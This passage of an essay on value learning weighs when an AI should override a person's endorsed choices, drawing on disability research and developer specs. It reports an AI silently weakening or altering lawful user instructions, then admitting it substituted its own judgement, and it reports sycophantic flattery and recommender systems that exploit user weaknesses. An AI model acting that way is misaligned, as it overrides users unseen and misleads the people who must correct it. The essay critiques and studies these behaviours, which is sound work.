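A learner at 27% or even 53% doesn't know whether the choice is a mistake, but it may still have to act. Let q be the chance that the choice expresses the person's values. Let A be the harm of overriding someone who means it, and B the harm of leaving a mistake alone. Overriding does less harm on average only if:

(1 − q)B > qA

At 20%, that is true whenever B is more than a quarter of A. At 27%, B has to be more than about three-eighths of A, and at 53% it has to be larger than A. An endorsement can therefore change what the learner should do even when the choice is more likely than not to be a mistake. Chamberlin would add that overriding an adult is wrong even when the adult is mistaken, which makes overriding harder to justify.

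The learner can often avoid this choice by asking a question that people who mean it and people who are mistaken would answer differently. Asking whether the person made the same decision last year, or what would change their mind, may be better than asking "Are you ill?", which is usually a poor question.

A value learner can also start with steps that are easy to undo. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells an AI agent to cancel his appointment with his psychiatrist and sell his flat. The agent could cancel the appointment, since he can book another, and tell him it will list the flat in three days if he still wants it to. But delay can be harmful. A buyer may withdraw, and a woman who believes her food is poisoned may starve while an agent keeps asking her questions.

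*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because a model's way of responding works more like a policy than a single decision. If an endorsed choice has a 27% chance of expressing the person's values, it does so for about 270 of the 1,000, and the other 730 are mistaken. Refusing everyone would wrong the 270, and complying without comment would fail many of the 730. Giving a clear warning and then helping would serve the 270 well and at least some of the 730.

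All of this concerns choices whose main risk is to the person making them. A man's endorsement is no evidence that he can drive safely during a psychotic episode, so the learner has to assess harm to others separately.

### Whose reports the learner hears

A learner can only weigh the reports it receives. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, argue that AI developers usually treat non-disabled people as the source of correct answers. Developers often train systems for blind people on descriptions by sighted people, and some measure sign-language systems against hearing interpreters. Disabled people often supply data or comment on a finished system, but they rarely help decide what data to collect or what counts as correct. Patients made much the same complaint about the DSM.

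Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found the same pattern in research on robots for autistic people. Most studies did not include autistic people in the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their views at any stage. Only 13.9% used robots that don't look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer such robots. Most studies that recorded eye contact did so for clinical purposes such as therapy, skills training or diagnosis. A learner's training data would therefore contain many examples of autistic people practising eye contact, but few of them saying whether they wanted to.

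Including more people would not produce a single answer. Rizvi also built AUTALIC, a collection of sentences from Reddit in which nine annotators labelled language that demeans autistic people. They disagreed strongly about some sentences. In a preliminary study, annotators even had trouble agreeing with their own earlier labels. Some sentences looked harmless until the annotators read the surrounding text, which might allude, for example, to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Rizvi compared language models' labels with the annotators', but such a comparison is hard to interpret when the annotators disagree.

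Researchers have also asked disabled people to judge the models. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write short stories about people with seven kinds of disability. Then 110 people with the relevant disabilities marked wording they found ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o did the same task, and more than 100 other disabled people compared the results. They agreed with the human and AI annotations about equally, but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and accessible in style. They valued the human annotations for their emotional depth and grounding in disability culture.

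The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The researchers told the human annotators to sound objective, like a spell checker, and to avoid "I" and personal anecdotes, which removed much of what disabled people know and a model doesn't. The model also wrote its notes as a single author, while the researchers assembled the human version from many people's answers. All 110 annotators had degrees and some training in disability or diversity, so they may share more errors than disabled people in general do.

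An earlier study by Phutane and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues cite, was less favorable to AI. Its disabled participants found AI explanations of ableism "cold and condescending". Phutane's team used short social-media comments instead of stories, which may explain some of the difference.

Disabled people don't all agree about such language either. In one of GPT-4o's stories, a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. In the second part of the study, 33% of participants called that sentence ableist. A developer who wanted "the disabled view" would have to choose between the third who objected and the rest.

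These studies test whether a model can recognise demeaning language. A model could do this perfectly and still override a disabled user's decision, so the studies are weak evidence about how models treat endorsements.

### Endorsements that the system produced

An AI system can also cause the endorsement it later counts as evidence. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's rules discouraged this, and that the company linked it partly to changes meant to incorporate user feedback better. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. If developers train the model on that approval, it learns to agree more, and the approval becomes worse evidence that its answers are good.

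In a simulation of a system that recommends videos, Gorman and Armstrong show how far approval and benefit can diverge. Each simulated user has five preferences, such as a taste for certain storylines, and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The system picks one of 1,000 videos each day and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. A system that knew everything about the user succeeded about 77% of the time, while one that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded about 46% of the time. But the first system was worth about −2.4 a day to users and the second about +3, where 0 is the value of doing something else.

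The result depends partly on Gorman and Armstrong's assumption that people get nothing of value from having their weaknesses exploited. Still, it shows why finishing a video is poor evidence that someone is glad to have watched it. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. This is a problem for value learning, because a system that separates people's mistakes from their values also learns how to exploit the mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong also cite research showing that a system that learns its goals while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate what it learns.

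A chatbot that affirms a delusion combines these problems. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are poisoning his water, and a chatbot agrees with him every night for a month. After much reflection, he says he stands by his decision to stop drinking it. Suppose also that 90% of people with a real reason to avoid the water would say this, as would perhaps 60% of mistaken people who hadn't talked to the chatbot. The likelihood ratio without the chatbot is then 1.5. If the chatbot's agreement raises the 60% to 88%, the ratio falls to 1.02, and his endorsement gives the system almost no evidence that he has a real reason to avoid the water. The system should apply the same discount if a chatbot keeps telling an autistic woman that her routines are unhealthy and she finally agrees.

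It is hard to know how often this happens. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often Claude might undermine users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reported that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. But a transcript can't show what the user would have believed without the conversation.

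An experiment could measure how much an assistant's opinion affects whether people later endorse their choices. Researchers could randomly assign people who are making an ordinary decision, such as whether to move to a smaller town, to an assistant that agrees with them, one that disagrees or one that only asks questions. A month later, an interviewer who didn't know which assistant each person had used would ask whether they stood by their choice. If the answers followed the assistant's opinion, developers would know roughly how much to discount endorsements that come after such conversations. Until then, a value learner should give more weight to what people said before they talked to it or what they told someone else, and developers should not reward it for approval that it can influence.

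### What developers tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's five central values is human agency, which means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

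The Spec also limits how a model may act on its view of what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it and help them think. But it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

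OpenAI thus lets a model judge whether the user is mistaken, but mostly leaves the decision to the user. Within OpenAI's safety rules, this is close to Chamberlin's right to be wrong. The same policy would keep a value learner from acting on its own estimate of R when the user objects.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email example is open to the same criticism, since most people have regretted sending one and few would mind a warning. A better test would be a user who says she has schizophrenia, has thought hard about it and wants help to stop taking her medication.

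Anthropic takes a similar position in Claude's constitution. It wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even if they may harm themselves. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Users who just want to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk. Claude should also attend to users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and encourage only reliance that they "would endorse on reflection".

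Claude may draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" to judge what is good for someone without imposing its own view. Anthropic says that, by this standard, both moralising and "enabling unhealthy patterns" are wrong. The standard is another form of consensus, and it is safest to rely on when people with many different kinds of life share it. A gay man's relationship would have counted as an unhealthy pattern under the consensus of 1955. Anthropic's respect for personal decisions should limit the damage from such an error, but a model might still express concern about the relationship every time the man mentioned it.

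Models do not always behave as their developers intend. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms or writing a personnel policy. The study counted how often the models weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted about three-quarters of the time that it had substituted its own judgement.

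Silent changes conflict with Anthropic's guidance, under which Claude may object to a request but should then try to do what the user wants. A personnel policy also affects employees, so Claude may sometimes have been protecting them, but it could have done that openly. Secrecy is particularly harmful in a value learner, because people who don't know it has overruled them can't correct it.

Business documents are a poor guide to how models treat personal decisions. Researchers could adapt the test by asking each model twice for help with, say, quitting a job and moving abroad, and mentioning in only one of the requests that the user has bipolar disorder. Some extra caution might be reasonable. But if the model silently changed the plan more often when the diagnosis was mentioned, it would be overriding the user without giving them a chance to object.
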